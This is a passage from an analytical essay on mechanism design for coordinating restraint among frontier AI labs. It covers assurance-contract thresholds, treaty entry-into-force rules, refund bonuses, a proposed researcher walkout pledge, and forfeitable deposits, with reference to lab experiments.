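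In half the groups, every contribution benefited everyone, so it was best for all six players to join. These groups chose a threshold of six in 86 of 120 rounds, and all six players joined in 82 of those, or 95%. In the other half, contributions after the third added no benefit, so it was best for three players to contribute and the rest to free ride. These groups chose a threshold of three in 59 rounds, but it took effect in only 28. In 18 of the 31 failures, the player who blocked the deal had voted for that threshold.

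A player who cared only about money would not have blocked the deal, because being one of three contributors was still profitable. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that some players disliked inequality enough to turn down a profit when free riders would have earned more. A lab's board might likewise reject a contract worth 5 to its own company and 30 to a rival, especially if it feared what the rival would do with its lead.

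The two experiments differ in several ways, so it is hard to say why unanimity worked so much better in the second. Its players chose the rule themselves and could see when their own decision was critical. Labs could copy both features by negotiating the threshold together and signing in public. But students playing for small sums are a poor guide to companies with billions of dollars at stake. Players in the Hamburg experiment also had identical payoffs, unlike real labs.

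### When one lab says no

Suppose three of the four labs value each lab's restraint at 10, as before, but the fourth doubts the danger and values each lab's restraint at 5. If all four restrain, the doubter gets 20 − 25 = −5, so it refuses to sign. With a threshold of four, the pledge then doesn't take effect and every lab gets 0, whereas with a threshold of three, the other labs would each get 5.

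The danger of a veto grows with the number of labs. If each lab independently has a 90% chance of being willing to sign, all the labs in a group of four are willing 66% of the time, but all the labs in a group of seven only 48% of the time. A threshold of three out of four would be met 95% of the time if every willing lab signed. But under that threshold willing labs have a reason to hold out, as the students in Hamburg often did.

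It is also hard to tell real doubt from a negotiating tactic. A lab that would gain 15 from a four-lab contract could pretend to doubt the danger, hoping that the others will lower the threshold and let it collect 30. The others could instead offer to cover a doubter's loss, which is small compared with the 45 they would gain between them, but then every lab would have a reason to claim it had doubts.

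Some labs may refuse to join on principle, or because their government wants them to compete. If a lab would refuse any terms, requiring its signature guarantees that the pledge never takes effect. A sponsor should leave that lab out and ask whether restraint by the remaining labs is still worth having. It is worth having in the prisoner's dilemma version as long as at least three labs remain, but not in the stag hunt.

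### Whose signatures should count?

If a threshold counts every lab equally, four small developers could trigger the contract while the company with the most powerful models stayed out. Treaties have avoided this problem by requiring that members account for a set share of the relevant activity, or by naming the countries that must join. McEvoy and colleagues describe several such rules, which differ greatly in how much power they give to a single country.

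| Treaty | Condition for taking effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1987 | 11 countries with at least two-thirds of 1986 consumption | Took effect in 1989 |
| Convention on the North-East Atlantic, 1992 | All 13 parties | Took effect in 1998 |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate, 1997 | 55 parties with at least 55% of the 1990 emissions it counted | Took effect in 2005 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | Has not taken effect |

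The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after a minimum number of countries had joined and they accounted for a minimum share of global consumption of the controlled substances. It named no country whose refusal would automatically block it. The required share ensured that the treaty would cover most consumption from the first day. The protocol also succeeded partly because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made free riding less attractive.

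A threshold set as a share of emissions can still give one party a veto. After the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the remaining industrialized countries could not reach the required 55% of emissions without Russia, so the protocol took effect only after Russia ratified it.

The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until all 44 states it names have ratified it, so each of them has a veto. The list was meant to cover every country with the technology to build nuclear weapons, since a ban that left one out might have been unacceptable to its rivals. After three decades, the treaty is still not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed it. The United States signed, but its Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

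A contract among labs could name its required signers or set a minimum share of the computing power used to develop frontier models. Suppose four labs have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of that computing power. A 75% threshold then requires both of the larger labs and at least one of the smaller ones. The two larger labs cannot free ride, because the contract fails if either stays out, but each smaller lab hopes the other will sign instead.

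Computing power is hard to use for the threshold because a lab's share can change greatly within a year, and outsiders may not know it. The Montreal and Kyoto rules relied on figures for a past year, which no country could change when deciding whether to join. A short list of named labs is simpler, and the contract could add a rule for replacing a lab that merges or falls behind.

### Deadlines, step-by-step pledges and newcomers

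A pledge with no deadline for joining favors whoever signs last. Suppose three labs have signed a contract to pause once a fourth joins. The fourth could finish training its next model and sign the day after, forcing the others to pause while they are behind. A deadline limits this advantage, and so does a fixed starting date announced well in advance. A deadline also protects the early signers, who might otherwise be bound years later in a very different market.

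The pledge needs an end date of its own. Labs may accept a 60-day pause more readily than an indefinite one, and they can sign a new contract if the first one goes well. But a short pledge lets a lab prepare to race as soon as it expires.

Bagnoli and Lipman explain why a pledge can fail if the restraint grows with the number of signatures, with each additional lab adding, say, 15 days to everyone's wait. When the neighbors want two streetlights and the collector buys as many as the offers cover, one of them may do better by offering less and settling for one light. Their game works because a slightly smaller contribution can lose the whole light. A lab that refused to sign would lose only 15 days of its rivals' restraint, so it would be tempted to free ride again. Bagnoli and Lipman's solution is to proceed in rounds. Labs could sign an all-or-nothing contract for 14 days and, only if that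 succeeded, another for 30.

Asking for less restraint may not attract more signers. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that few players joined a coalition that required members to take full account of each other's benefits. Less demanding terms attracted no more members, although theory predicted they would. Results improved substantially when each member proposed a minimum contribution and the smallest proposal became binding for all. In a contract among labs, each lab could name the longest wait it would accept, and the shortest would bind them all. No lab would have to wait longer than it had proposed, but one reluctant lab could shorten the wait for everyone.

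Newcomers are a problem even after a contract has taken effect. If a fifth lab reaches the frontier while the four signers hold back, it gets 40 by racing and 50 − 25 = 25 by joining them, so it races. In the prisoner's dilemma version, the signers still get 15 each. In the stag hunt version, their restraint becomes useless, and each loses 25 for as long as they hold back.

The contract could therefore release its signers if a new frontier lab does not join within a set period. The newcomer would then do better to join in either version of the game, because if it refuses, all five labs race and it gets 0. The release has to be automatic. In the prisoner's dilemma, the four signers would rather carry on without the newcomer than give up their 15, and a newcomer that knew this would not believe a threat to end the agreement. But an automatic release also lets a single stubborn newcomer end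 an agreement that was still worth having.

### A pledge for researchers

In May 2026 a researcher proposed an assurance contract for lab employees. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests that each signer promise to stop working on advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier lab also sign. The proposal leaves both numbers open and provisionally lists the labs as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

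Signers would not have to resign. They could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. The organizers would first run a survey to find out whether any version of the pledge was acceptable. If so, they would build a secure website that checked where each signer worked and kept the names secret unless the pledge took effect. The site would publish a running total of signers at each lab without naming the lab. According to the proposal, these totals would carry more weight than an ordinary open letter because signers would be offering to make a sacrifice.

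Researchers who stop work against their managers' wishes could lose their jobs and their unvested shares, which become theirs only if they stay and can be worth millions of dollars. Those on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might also face government scrutiny. The organizers would have to confirm where people work without alerting their employers, and the proposal's author doubts that there is a risk-free way to verify a work email address.

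The threshold is also demanding, because the pledge needs *N* people at every lab, so the staff of any one of the seven can block it. Support might be uneven, judging by the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*. By July 28 the statement had 1,134 signers, including 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that xAI was conspicuously missing, and quoted an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, but only 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

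If all of those signers had joined the walkout, four companies would have met a threshold of 50 per lab. But losing 50 people might hardly slow down a lab with 10,000 employees. A threshold of 500 would matter more, but only Anthropic would have reached it. Real support for a walkout is probably much lower, because signing a statement is far easier than stopping work, and nearly a quarter of the signers stayed anonymous even for that.

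Two other features could weaken the pledge. Once a lab has *N* signers, another signature there doesn't help trigger the walkout, so a researcher who wants a slowdown can leave signing to colleagues. The proposal would also let people withdraw if their circumstances change. Because the totals would be public, someone could sign while the total was far below the threshold and withdraw as it got close. Limiting withdrawals to people who have left their lab, or closing them once the total passes a certain level, would make the signatures more reliable.

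A walkout would also do less to slow a lab that could continue without its researchers. The proposal's author thought in May that labs still needed their researchers, but accepted that the researchers may be running out of time to have a major impact.

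## Can paying signers of a failed deal make joining the safe choice?

A pledge that needs all four labs can fail simply because a lab expects a rival to refuse and so has no particular reason to sign. A dominant assurance contract gives that lab a reason by paying signers a refund bonus if the deal fails. Tabarrok designed the contract to make signing the dominant choice, meaning the best one whatever everyone else does.

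### Ten people and an $800 project

Tabarrok's simplest example comes from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017). A project costs $800, and ten people each value it at $100. The sponsor asks each person for $80 and goes ahead only if all ten agree. If anyone refuses, the sponsor returns the others' money and adds a bonus of, say, $5 each.

| What the other nine do | Gain from signing | Gain from refusing |
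|---|---|---|
| All nine sign | $100 − $80 = $20 | $0 |
| At least one refuses | $5 | $0 |

Signing is better in both rows, because it earns a person $5 if anyone else refuses and secures the project if everyone else signs. All ten therefore sign, the project goes ahead and the sponsor never pays the bonus. Tabarrok compares this to bank deposit insurance. Savers who know they will get their money back have no reason to rush to withdraw it, so the insurer never has to pay.

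Under an ordinary assurance contract, the $5 in the table would be $0. In theory, even a tiny bonus is enough if it exceeds the cost of signing. People must also believe they would receive it, so the sponsor needs a legal duty to pay.

Signing is dominant only because the project needs every signature. Suppose the sponsor asks each signer for $90 and needs only nine of the ten people. In Tabarrok's model, exactly nine then sign and gain $10 each, while the tenth pays nothing and gains $100. The bonus still prevents everyone from refusing, because anyone who expected the contract to fail would sign to collect the bonus. But it does not stop the tenth person from free riding, and the model does not predict who that will be.

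### What the sponsor has to know

The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that people have a selfish reason to understate what a public good is worth to them. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) presents refund bonuses as a challenge to Samuelson's conclusion that markets cannot supply public goods, but only for some types of these goods. A dominant assurance contract does not make people reveal how much they value the good, so the sponsor has to estimate this before setting a price.

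Misjudging how much people value the project can be expensive for the sponsor. If one of the ten values it at only $60 and refuses to pay $80, the sponsor owes the other nine $45. If all ten value it at $60, the project is not worth its cost, but nine may still sign because each expects the tenth to refuse, and the sponsor again pays $45. This is insincere signing, in which people join a contract because they expect it to fail.

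Tabarrok also modeled a profit-seeking sponsor who knows only how the deal's value to each person varies across a group. If those values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the sponsor profits most by setting the threshold at about half the group, and the contract succeeds about half the time. In a large group with this spread, the bonus also has to be about as large as the price. If the values of 100 people instead cluster closely around the average, the contract succeeds more than 99% of the time.

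*Scaling Laws for Dominant Assurance Contracts* similarly argues that these contracts are unlikely to raise large sums in most realistic conditions, because it is hard to find many people who value the good above some minimum. The sponsor of a restraint pledge could easily find the labs, since only a few matter, but would not know how much each valued restraint.

The sponsor would also have to define restraint, which the chief executives who in September endorsed a slower pace did not do. In a talk recorded in Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, Tabarrok recommended the method for cases where people already know what the public good is and need only contributions.

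### What happens when volunteers can earn a bonus

Later versions let people choose how much to contribute. Zubrickas (2014), in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, made each person's bonus proportional to the amount they offered. If the total would otherwise fall short, someone could earn a larger bonus by offering a little more, and this competition pushes the total up to the target.

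*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) reports a laboratory test of the idea. In theory, the project always goes ahead if the bonuses total no more than its net value ($200 in the ten-person example). The volunteers responded to the bonuses broadly as predicted but made systematic errors.

A later experiment was closer to real crowdfunding. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, put students in groups of ten and gave each group two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student privately learned what the project was worth to them, from 20 to 100. They could contribute as often as they liked and see what others had given. Some campaigns offered a refund bonus of 20% of each contribution, while others offered it only for contributions in the first minute.

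| | No bonus | Bonus at any time | Bonus in first minute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that succeeded | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall in failed campaigns | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average bonuses per campaign | 0 | 21 | 13 |

Both bonuses significantly increased the success rate, with no statistically significant difference between them, but the early bonus was clearly cheaper. When students could earn the bonus at any time, many waited until the last few seconds, and some campaigns ran out of time. A sponsor of a restraint pledge could likewise pay only the labs that signed in the first half of the signing period.

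The size of the bonus also seemed to matter. With an early bonus of 10% instead of 20%, only 49% of campaigns succeeded, not much more than with no bonus. Even with the best bonus, a third of campaigns failed, although the projects were worth about twice their cost on average. Campaigns also succeeded less often in later rounds. Every project was worth more than it cost, so the experiment did not test whether bonuses would attract people to bad projects.

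Some groups reach a threshold with little help. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, studied a game in which every contribution brought some benefit and reaching a threshold brought more. Almost all groups reached the threshold, and automatic refunds made only a small difference to contributions. The study tested ordinary refunds, not bonuses, but its result is a reason not to assume that the gains found in 2021 would carry over to every setting.

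### Trials with real money

In *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)*, the blogger Moyamo (2023) knew of only four trials of these contracts outside the laboratory. One raised $300 from 20 people for the Center for Election Science. A writer who wanted ten people to pay $25 each for a book review found only nine. An appeal for $700 for house dinners also failed. A web developer asked for play money to add a dark mode to a site, missed the target and added it anyway. People have less reason to contribute if they expect the sponsor to deliver anyway.

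Moyamo then used the same kind of contract to ask for $629 for a month's work on a platform for such contracts. Tabarrok publicized the campaign in Marginal Revolution's *Towards a Platform for Dominant Assurance Contracts* (2023), and invited anyone who thought nobody would support it to pledge and "make some money". Pledges soon reached nearly three times the target, so anyone who had pledged expecting the campaign to fail helped pay for the platform instead. The platform opened that November with three projects, as *Update 2 to Dominant Assurance Contract Platform EnsureDone* announced.

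These trials are weak evidence that bonuses work. The sums were small, the trials had no comparison campaigns without a bonus, and the inventor of the contract helped with Moyamo's campaign.

### A bonus for the four labs

Suppose a sponsor promises to pay each signing lab 5 if the pledge fails. The prisoner's dilemma version then has these payoffs.

| Other labs that sign | Threshold of four: sign | Threshold of four: refuse | Threshold of three: sign | Threshold of three: refuse |
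|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 30 |

With a threshold of four, signing is now strictly better than refusing. If signing costs 1, any bonus above 1 covers the cost, no matter how unlikely the rivals are to sign. The same is true in the stag hunt.

With a threshold of three, a lab that expects all three rivals to sign still prefers to stay out, which earns it 30 instead of 15. No bonus can change that, because the sponsor pays only if the pledge fails. But the bonus helps if the labs are unsure what the others will do. A lab gains 5 by signing unless all three rivals sign, in which case it loses 15. If each rival signs with probability *p*, the expected gain and loss are equal when 5(1 − *p*³) = 15*p*³, so *p* is about 63%, up from 50% without a bonus. The chance that at least three labs sign rises from 31% to 53%, and the sponsor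 pays about 4 on average.

Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment with similar incentives. Tabarrok, Cason and Zubrickas asked volunteers to act as owners of separate assets. A buyer needed several owners to sell, but those who held out could earn more. In the second half of the sessions, the bonus increased the number of sales by 35%, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often as without it. This is the best evidence that a bonus could help a pledge that allows free riding.

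A bonus can also be too large. If it exceeded 15, a signer of the four-lab pledge would be better off if the pledge failed. If it exceeded 20, three labs could profitably sign and pay the fourth to refuse. With a bonus of 24, for example, the three signers would receive 72 in total, more than the 60 that all four labs would gain from restraint.

### Signing in the hope that a rival refuses

Suppose two of the four labs are doubters. They value each lab's restraint at 5 instead of 10, so each loses 5 if all four labs restrain themselves. With a threshold of four and a bonus of 5, a doubter who signs gains 5 if the other refuses but loses 5 if both sign.

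If only one doubter signs, the sponsor pays 15 to the three signers. If neither doubter knows what the other will do, each might sign with a probability of one half. Both then sign a quarter of the time, and the pledge binds two labs that never wanted it. *Alex Tabarrok advocates for crowdfunding systems with refund* suggests that bonuses may trap people who consider only the direct effects of their own choices. The four labs together still gain 20 in this example, but a lab that signed insincerely would be more tempted to break the pledge or look for loopholes.

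A lab can sign insincerely with less risk if it sees a rival refuse first. After that refusal, the four-lab pledge can no longer succeed, so even a lab that strongly opposes restraint can sign and collect the bonus. A reader of Moyamo's post foresaw a similar problem in crowdfunding, where people could pledge on the last day to campaigns that were likely to fail. The sponsor of a restraint pledge could prevent this by closing the contract as soon as one lab refuses and paying only the labs that had already signed.

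The bonus would also make signatures harder to interpret. A lab that signs without one probably wants restraint, or at least wants to appear to, but a lab offered a bonus may sign because it expects the deal to fail and wants the payment.

### Who would pay the bonus?

A sponsor who promises each signer 5 units if the pledge fails has to set aside 15, because a four-lab pledge can fail with as many as three signatures. If one unit in the example were worth $1 billion, the sponsor would need $15 billion, far more than most charitable foundations could risk.

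The sponsor could offer much less if every lab would gain from the pledge and only the cost of signing stood in the way. A few million dollars might cover the legal work, but it would not persuade a lab that doubts it would benefit, and it might not make up for a bad reaction from investors. The students in the 2021 experiment responded best to a payment of 20% of their contribution. The equivalent payment for a lab that gives up 25 by restraining is 5, though companies may not respond the same way.

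In crowdfunding, a sponsor can pay for failed campaigns with the profits from successful ones. Cason and colleagues calculated that a sponsor who set the target 10% above the project's cost would earn slightly more per campaign with the early bonus than with no bonus. A restraint pledge earns the sponsor nothing unless the labs agree to pay a fee when it takes effect. If each of the four labs paid 1, the sponsor would collect 4 from a success and lose 15 if a single lab refused, so it would need about a 79% chance of success to break even. An investor who thought the chance was higher than that could fund the bonus in return for the fees, as Moyamo suggested for crowdfunding.

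An offer to pay could itself persuade labs that the pledge is likely to succeed. In *Signaling Quality*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2025) argue that refund bonuses can show investors which crowdfunding projects are good. Offering a bonus costs the sponsor of a good project less because it is less likely to have to pay. Similarly, a sponsor that had privately asked the labs about their intentions would risk its own money only if the answers were encouraging.

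### Blame may matter more than money

If three labs signed a pledge and the fourth refused, everyone would know which lab had stopped the deal. That lab might lose recruits or customers, or face tougher regulation. If the blame did it harm equal to losing 5, it would have as much incentive to sign as if it were offered a bonus of 5, and the sponsor would pay nothing.

Blame can also get a lab to sign when a bonus cannot. With a threshold of three, signing would be better than free riding for the fourth lab if blame for staying out lowered its payoff by more than 15. Tabarrok recognized the same possibility in the town that needed a dike, where fear of the neighbors' blame might keep someone from staying at home.

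Nobody has measured how much blame for refusing would harm a lab. It would probably do less harm if several labs refused, or if the only lab that refused could convincingly criticize the terms. A sponsor that wanted to rely on blame should therefore negotiate the terms with all four labs first and publish each lab's answer.

The bonus might also weaken the effect of blame by making the scheme look disreputable. The top comment on the house-dinner appeal called it a scam. An AI company that collected money from a charity because a safety agreement had failed would be easy to criticize, even if it had signed sincerely. The sponsor could instead reimburse legal costs or donate each signer's bonus to safety research, although a donation would give the lab less reason to sign.

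### A suggestion for engineers

A commenter on an online forum suggested offering a dominant assurance contract to engineers at leading AI labs. If at least 90% of the engineers at every lab on a list signed by the end of 2024, all the signers would resign. Otherwise, each signer would get $500. The commenter also suggested a version for the labs' leaders, in which labs willing to sign would get money from an investment round if too few others signed.

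The idea was never worked out in detail, and it had no sponsor and no way to check who had signed. Another participant objected that engineers at each lab think their own employer is more responsible than its rivals, so they would consider leaving irresponsible. A bonus would not solve this problem, because those engineers do not want the walkout to happen.

Some engineers who oppose the walkout might sign anyway, because a 90% threshold at every lab is so demanding that they could reasonably expect the contract to fail and pay them $500 each. With 5,000 signers, a failure would cost the sponsor $2.5 million. If the contract did reach its threshold, nothing in the proposal would make the signers resign.

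## How does a forfeitable deposit keep signers to their word?

An assurance contract protects a lab from holding back alone, but it doesn't stop a lab from signing and then racing in secret. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the four-lab example, a lab gains 15 by cheating this way. A deposit removes this temptation if a lab that cheats can expect to lose at least as much as it gains.

### The deposit condition

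Suppose each lab has placed a deposit of *D* in escrow, and a lab that cheats loses it with probability *q*. A lab loses its deposit only if someone notices the breach and an adjudicator (the person or body that rules on breaches) confirms it. A lab that keeps its word gets 15 and its deposit back. A lab that cheats gets 30 but loses *qD* on average. A lab therefore gains nothing by cheating if *qD* is at least 15, so the deposit has to be at least 15/*q*.

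If cheating always leads to forfeiture, a deposit of 15 makes a lab indifferent between cheating and complying, and a larger one makes it prefer to comply. The break-even deposit rises to 30 if only half of breaches lead to forfeiture, and to 150 if only one in ten does, which is ten times what a lab gains from the whole agreement. In the stag hunt, a lab that cheats loses 15 even without a deposit, so the deposit's only use is to reassure the other labs.

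The condition assumes that the ruling is prompt and accurate, and that rivals keep holding back no matter what they discover. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps a cheat's chance of losing its deposit at 50%.

| Assumption | Deposit needed | Average cost to an honest lab |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, accurate ruling | 30 | 0 |
| Ruling takes two years | 43 | 13 |
| Rivals find out halfway through and race again | 15 | 0 |
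| One honest lab in ten loses its deposit by mistake | 37.5 | 3.75 |
| One honest lab in four loses its deposit by mistake | 60 | 15 |

The figures for a two-year delay assume that the labs' investors expect a return of 20% a year. At that rate, losing 43 two years from now deters a lab about as much as losing 30 today. Honest labs also cannot use their deposits during the delay, so each gives up returns worth 13, nearly all of the 15 it gains from the pledge. Interest on the deposit would cover part of this cost, but not all of it if the labs could earn more elsewhere.

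Mistaken rulings can be even more expensive. If an honest lab loses its deposit with probability *w*, cheating raises the risk of forfeiture only from *w* to *q*, so the deposit has to be at least 15/(*q* − *w*). If *w* is 1/4, an honest lab's expected loss is 15, which cancels its entire gain from signing. In this example, the pledge is worth signing only if a lab that cheats is more than twice as likely to lose its deposit as an honest one.

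### What rivals do when they find out

If rivals discover a breach halfway through the pledge and start racing again, the lab that cheated gains 7.5 in the first half and loses 7.5 in the second. It gains nothing overall if it is caught, so a deposit of 15 is enough to offset the chance of getting away with it. This assumes that payoffs build up evenly over time, but a lab that had used the first half to train a much better model would keep its lead.

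The threat to race again may also not be believable. The three honest labs still get 5 each if they carry on without the cheat, and 0 if they all race, so a cheat might reasonably expect them to carry on.

People don't always calculate in this way, though. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices moved a player forward 1.5 times as fast but increased the risk of a setback that could make the player lose the race. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to choose it more often. A discovered breach could therefore easily restart the race, even if the honest labs would do better to stay calm.

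The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that larger penalties deter people as smoothly as the deposit condition implies. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often players chose unsafe development. But a setback at the end of a game differs from losing a deposit, and the findings about rivals came from analyses that were not planned in advance.

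### Paying the deposit late

If labs can see what their rivals are doing, the fear of restarting the race can provide much of the deterrence that a deposit would. Suppose a pledge lasts four quarters and each lab's gain of 15 is spread evenly over them. A lab that cheats in the first quarter gains 3.75, but loses 11.25 if its rivals notice and race for the remaining three quarters. In the last quarter, a lab still gains 3.75 by cheating and has no later quarters to lose, so all four labs race. If they expect this, they have nothing to lose by cheating in the third quarter either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier quarter, so the agreement fails from the start.

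*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that deposits can prevent this unraveling even if players pay them in stages. In the example, each lab could pay a deposit of just over 3.75 shortly before the last quarter. A lab that refused would set off the race early and lose the 3.75 it would have gained in that quarter, so it would rather pay. Salizzoni and colleagues point out that a single deposit at the start is the most expensive option, because the players go without their money for longest. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two or three rounds can be enough for the mechanism to work.

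The proof requires every player to see what the others have done in each round. Labs that can race in secret for months don't meet this requirement, so they would have to pay larger deposits, and pay them earlier. The intermediary that holds the deposits also has to see what the players do and follow a refund rule announced before the start.

### A deposit that binds only if everyone pays

No sensible lab would pay a deposit before its rivals had committed. Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, solved this problem by combining the deposit with a threshold. Their mechanism would work as follows for the four labs:

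1. Each lab decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution.
2. If any lab has not paid, the institution returns all the deposits and every lab is free to race.
3. If all four have paid, the pledge takes effect. The institution refunds each lab that restrains itself and keeps the deposit of any lab that does not.

*Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2007), an earlier version of the paper, gives the mathematics. Once all the deposits are in, complying is the best choice whatever the others do, if the deposit exceeds the cost of contributing minus the contributor's own share of the benefit. For a lab, the deposit must exceed 25 − 10 = 15, the same figure as before, because the model assumes the institution always recognizes a breach.

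The deposit makes joining safe by deterring cheating, and the threshold ensures that no lab's deposit is at risk until all the labs have paid. Like an ordinary assurance contract, the scheme can still fail if labs expect each other to refuse, and a fee makes this more likely. If the institution keeps a fee of 0.6, or 2% of a deposit of 30, there are exactly two equilibria, one in which all four labs pay and one in which none does. A lab should then pay if it sees more than a 4% chance that all three rivals will pay. A refund bonus larger than the fee would make paying worthwhile even if the rivals refused.

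The great practical advantage of a deposit is that nobody has to collect a fine from an unwilling lab. Gerber and Wichardt had climate treaties in mind, where no world government can make countries pay, and the institution in their scheme only has to resist demands for the money back. They also suggest that depositors could have to prove that they complied. That is reasonable for a country that promised to build wind farms, but a lab would have to prove that it had not secretly trained a model, which is harder. Putting the burden of proof on labs would therefore catch more cheats but also cause more honest labs to lose their deposits.

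A player also needs enough money for both the deposit and the contribution. For players who don't have enough, Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing the project into steps and returning the deposits after each one. If a year-long pledge became four quarterly pledges, a lab would gain 3.75 by cheating for one quarter. With a 50% chance of forfeiture, a deposit of 7.5 would be enough, and the lab could reuse the same money each quarter. But a breach discovered after the institution had returned that quarter's deposit would go unpunished.

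### What happens when people pay deposits

Cherry and McEvoy (2013) tested a forfeitable deposit in the laboratory in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*. Players decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough joined, the members chose their contributions, and those who complied got their deposits back.

When the agreement required everyone to join, groups achieved nearly all of the possible gains, which would be nearly 15 for each lab in the four-lab example. Students in the Hamburg experiment averaged the equivalent of 10.2 under a unanimity rule, although a computer made sure that members complied. The experiments are too different for a close comparison, but the deposit evidently did not deter many of Cherry and McEvoy's players.

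Deposits were far less effective when only some of the players had to join, and they sometimes disrupted cooperation. Theory explains at least part of this. With a threshold of three, deposits can stop the three signers from cheating, but the fourth lab has nothing to forfeit and still gets 30.

*When Does Informal Enforcement Work?*, an experiment published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, supports the same conclusion. Its players could free ride by staying out of an agreement or by joining it and breaking their word. Enforcing compliance did not improve compliance unless there was also enforcement against staying out. With both, compliance rose significantly. A pledge that requires all four labs and a forfeitable deposit has both kinds of enforcement, because a lab that breaks its word loses its deposit and a lab that stays out ends the restraint it hoped to benefit from.

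Enforcement can also backfire if members have to pay for it. In experiments by McEvoy (2008), coalition members could break their commitments and had to finance the enforcement themselves. Overall contributions fell, partly because many members cheated and partly because a coalition needed more members to be worth joining. In the four-lab example, three labs that restrain themselves get 5 each, so if monitoring costs each signer 6, only a four-lab pledge is worthwhile. Contributions in the experiments rose significantly when everyone had to join for a coalition to form.

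The deposit size needed in practice is less clear. In *Efficiency in the trust game*, Bracht and Feltovich (2007) studied pairs in which one player could invest money with another, who could then keep all the proceeds. The second player first put money in escrow, which they would forfeit if they kept the proceeds. When players chose a deposit large enough to make honesty more profitable, the outcomes were efficient, as theory predicts.

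In *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, Cherry and McEvoy (2017) found that even deposits too small to deter cheating helped groups cooperate. The agreements also remained highly effective when players were unsure how much they would benefit from cooperation. Cherry and McEvoy suggest that the deposits helped players coordinate. If a lab would hold back once it trusted its rivals to do the same, a small deposit might be enough to create that trust. But a small deposit would still leave a lab in a prisoner's dilemma with a reason to cheat. The lab might also be able to hide a training run, whereas an experimenter can see exactly what every player has contributed.

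### Deposits as hostages and signals

Deposits are a modern version of an old way to make promises believable. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling discussed how rulers once exchanged hostages to guarantee agreements. Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in his 1983 article *Credible Commitments*. A company can reassure a trading partner by putting something valuable at risk, such as a specialized factory that would be worth little if the relationship ended.

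Williamson also noticed that a valuable hostage may tempt the person holding it to keep it. A king who loves two daughters equally should send the one his rival would be less eager to keep. The best hostage is therefore painful to lose but worth little to anyone else. Money is a poor hostage by this standard, because it is worth as much to whoever receives it as to the lab that loses it.

A deposit can also reveal what a lab intends to do. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has studied "costly signals" in AI, which are statements or actions that cost the sender something if it fails to keep its word. One type is a reducible cost, which the sender pays up front but can offset later through its actions. A refundable deposit fits this description. An honest lab that deposits 30 for a year, when it could have earned 10% on the money, loses 3. A lab that plans to cheat expects to lose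 another 15. The chief executives' September endorsements of a slower pace did not separate honest labs from cheats in this way.

*Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* (McEvoy, 2013) argues that a penalty must be large enough to deter cheating and credible, meaning that someone will impose it. A deposit is more credible than a fine because the cheat has already handed over the money. But its credibility also depends on who gets the money, since the recipient may prefer to make a deal with the cheat.

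### Who should get a forfeited deposit?

In Salizzoni and colleagues' mathematical model, the forfeited deposit can go to anyone except the player who broke the agreement. In practice, the choice of recipient affects whether labs make false accusations and whether they are too lenient with a cheat.

There is a good case for paying forfeited deposits to the other labs. In the example, a lab that cheats costs each of its three rivals 10, so dividing its deposit of 30 equally among them would compensate them exactly. Paying the rivals would also reduce the harm from mistaken rulings. A lab would sometimes lose its own deposit unfairly, but it would also receive shares of its rivals' forfeited deposits, and if the labs were equal, the losses and gains would cancel out on average.

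The disadvantage is that each rival would gain 10 from a successful accusation, even a false one. Labs would have a reason to challenge every ambiguous training run, and the adjudicator would have to treat their evidence with suspicion. The contract could make a lab pay the costs of its failed complaints, but this might also discourage honest labs from reporting what they know.

Paying forfeited deposits to rivals can even make cheating profitable. Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, shows that a cheat may be able to recover part of its penalty from the players who receive it. Suppose the contract gives the whole deposit to the lab that reports a breach. A lab could cheat after arranging for a friendly rival to report it and return most of the money. Before the transfer, the cheat has 30 and its partner has 5. If they split the total evenly, each gets 17.5, compared with 15 if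 both had been honest. The other two labs each drop to 5. Raising the deposit doesn't help, because the money stays between the cheat and its partner.

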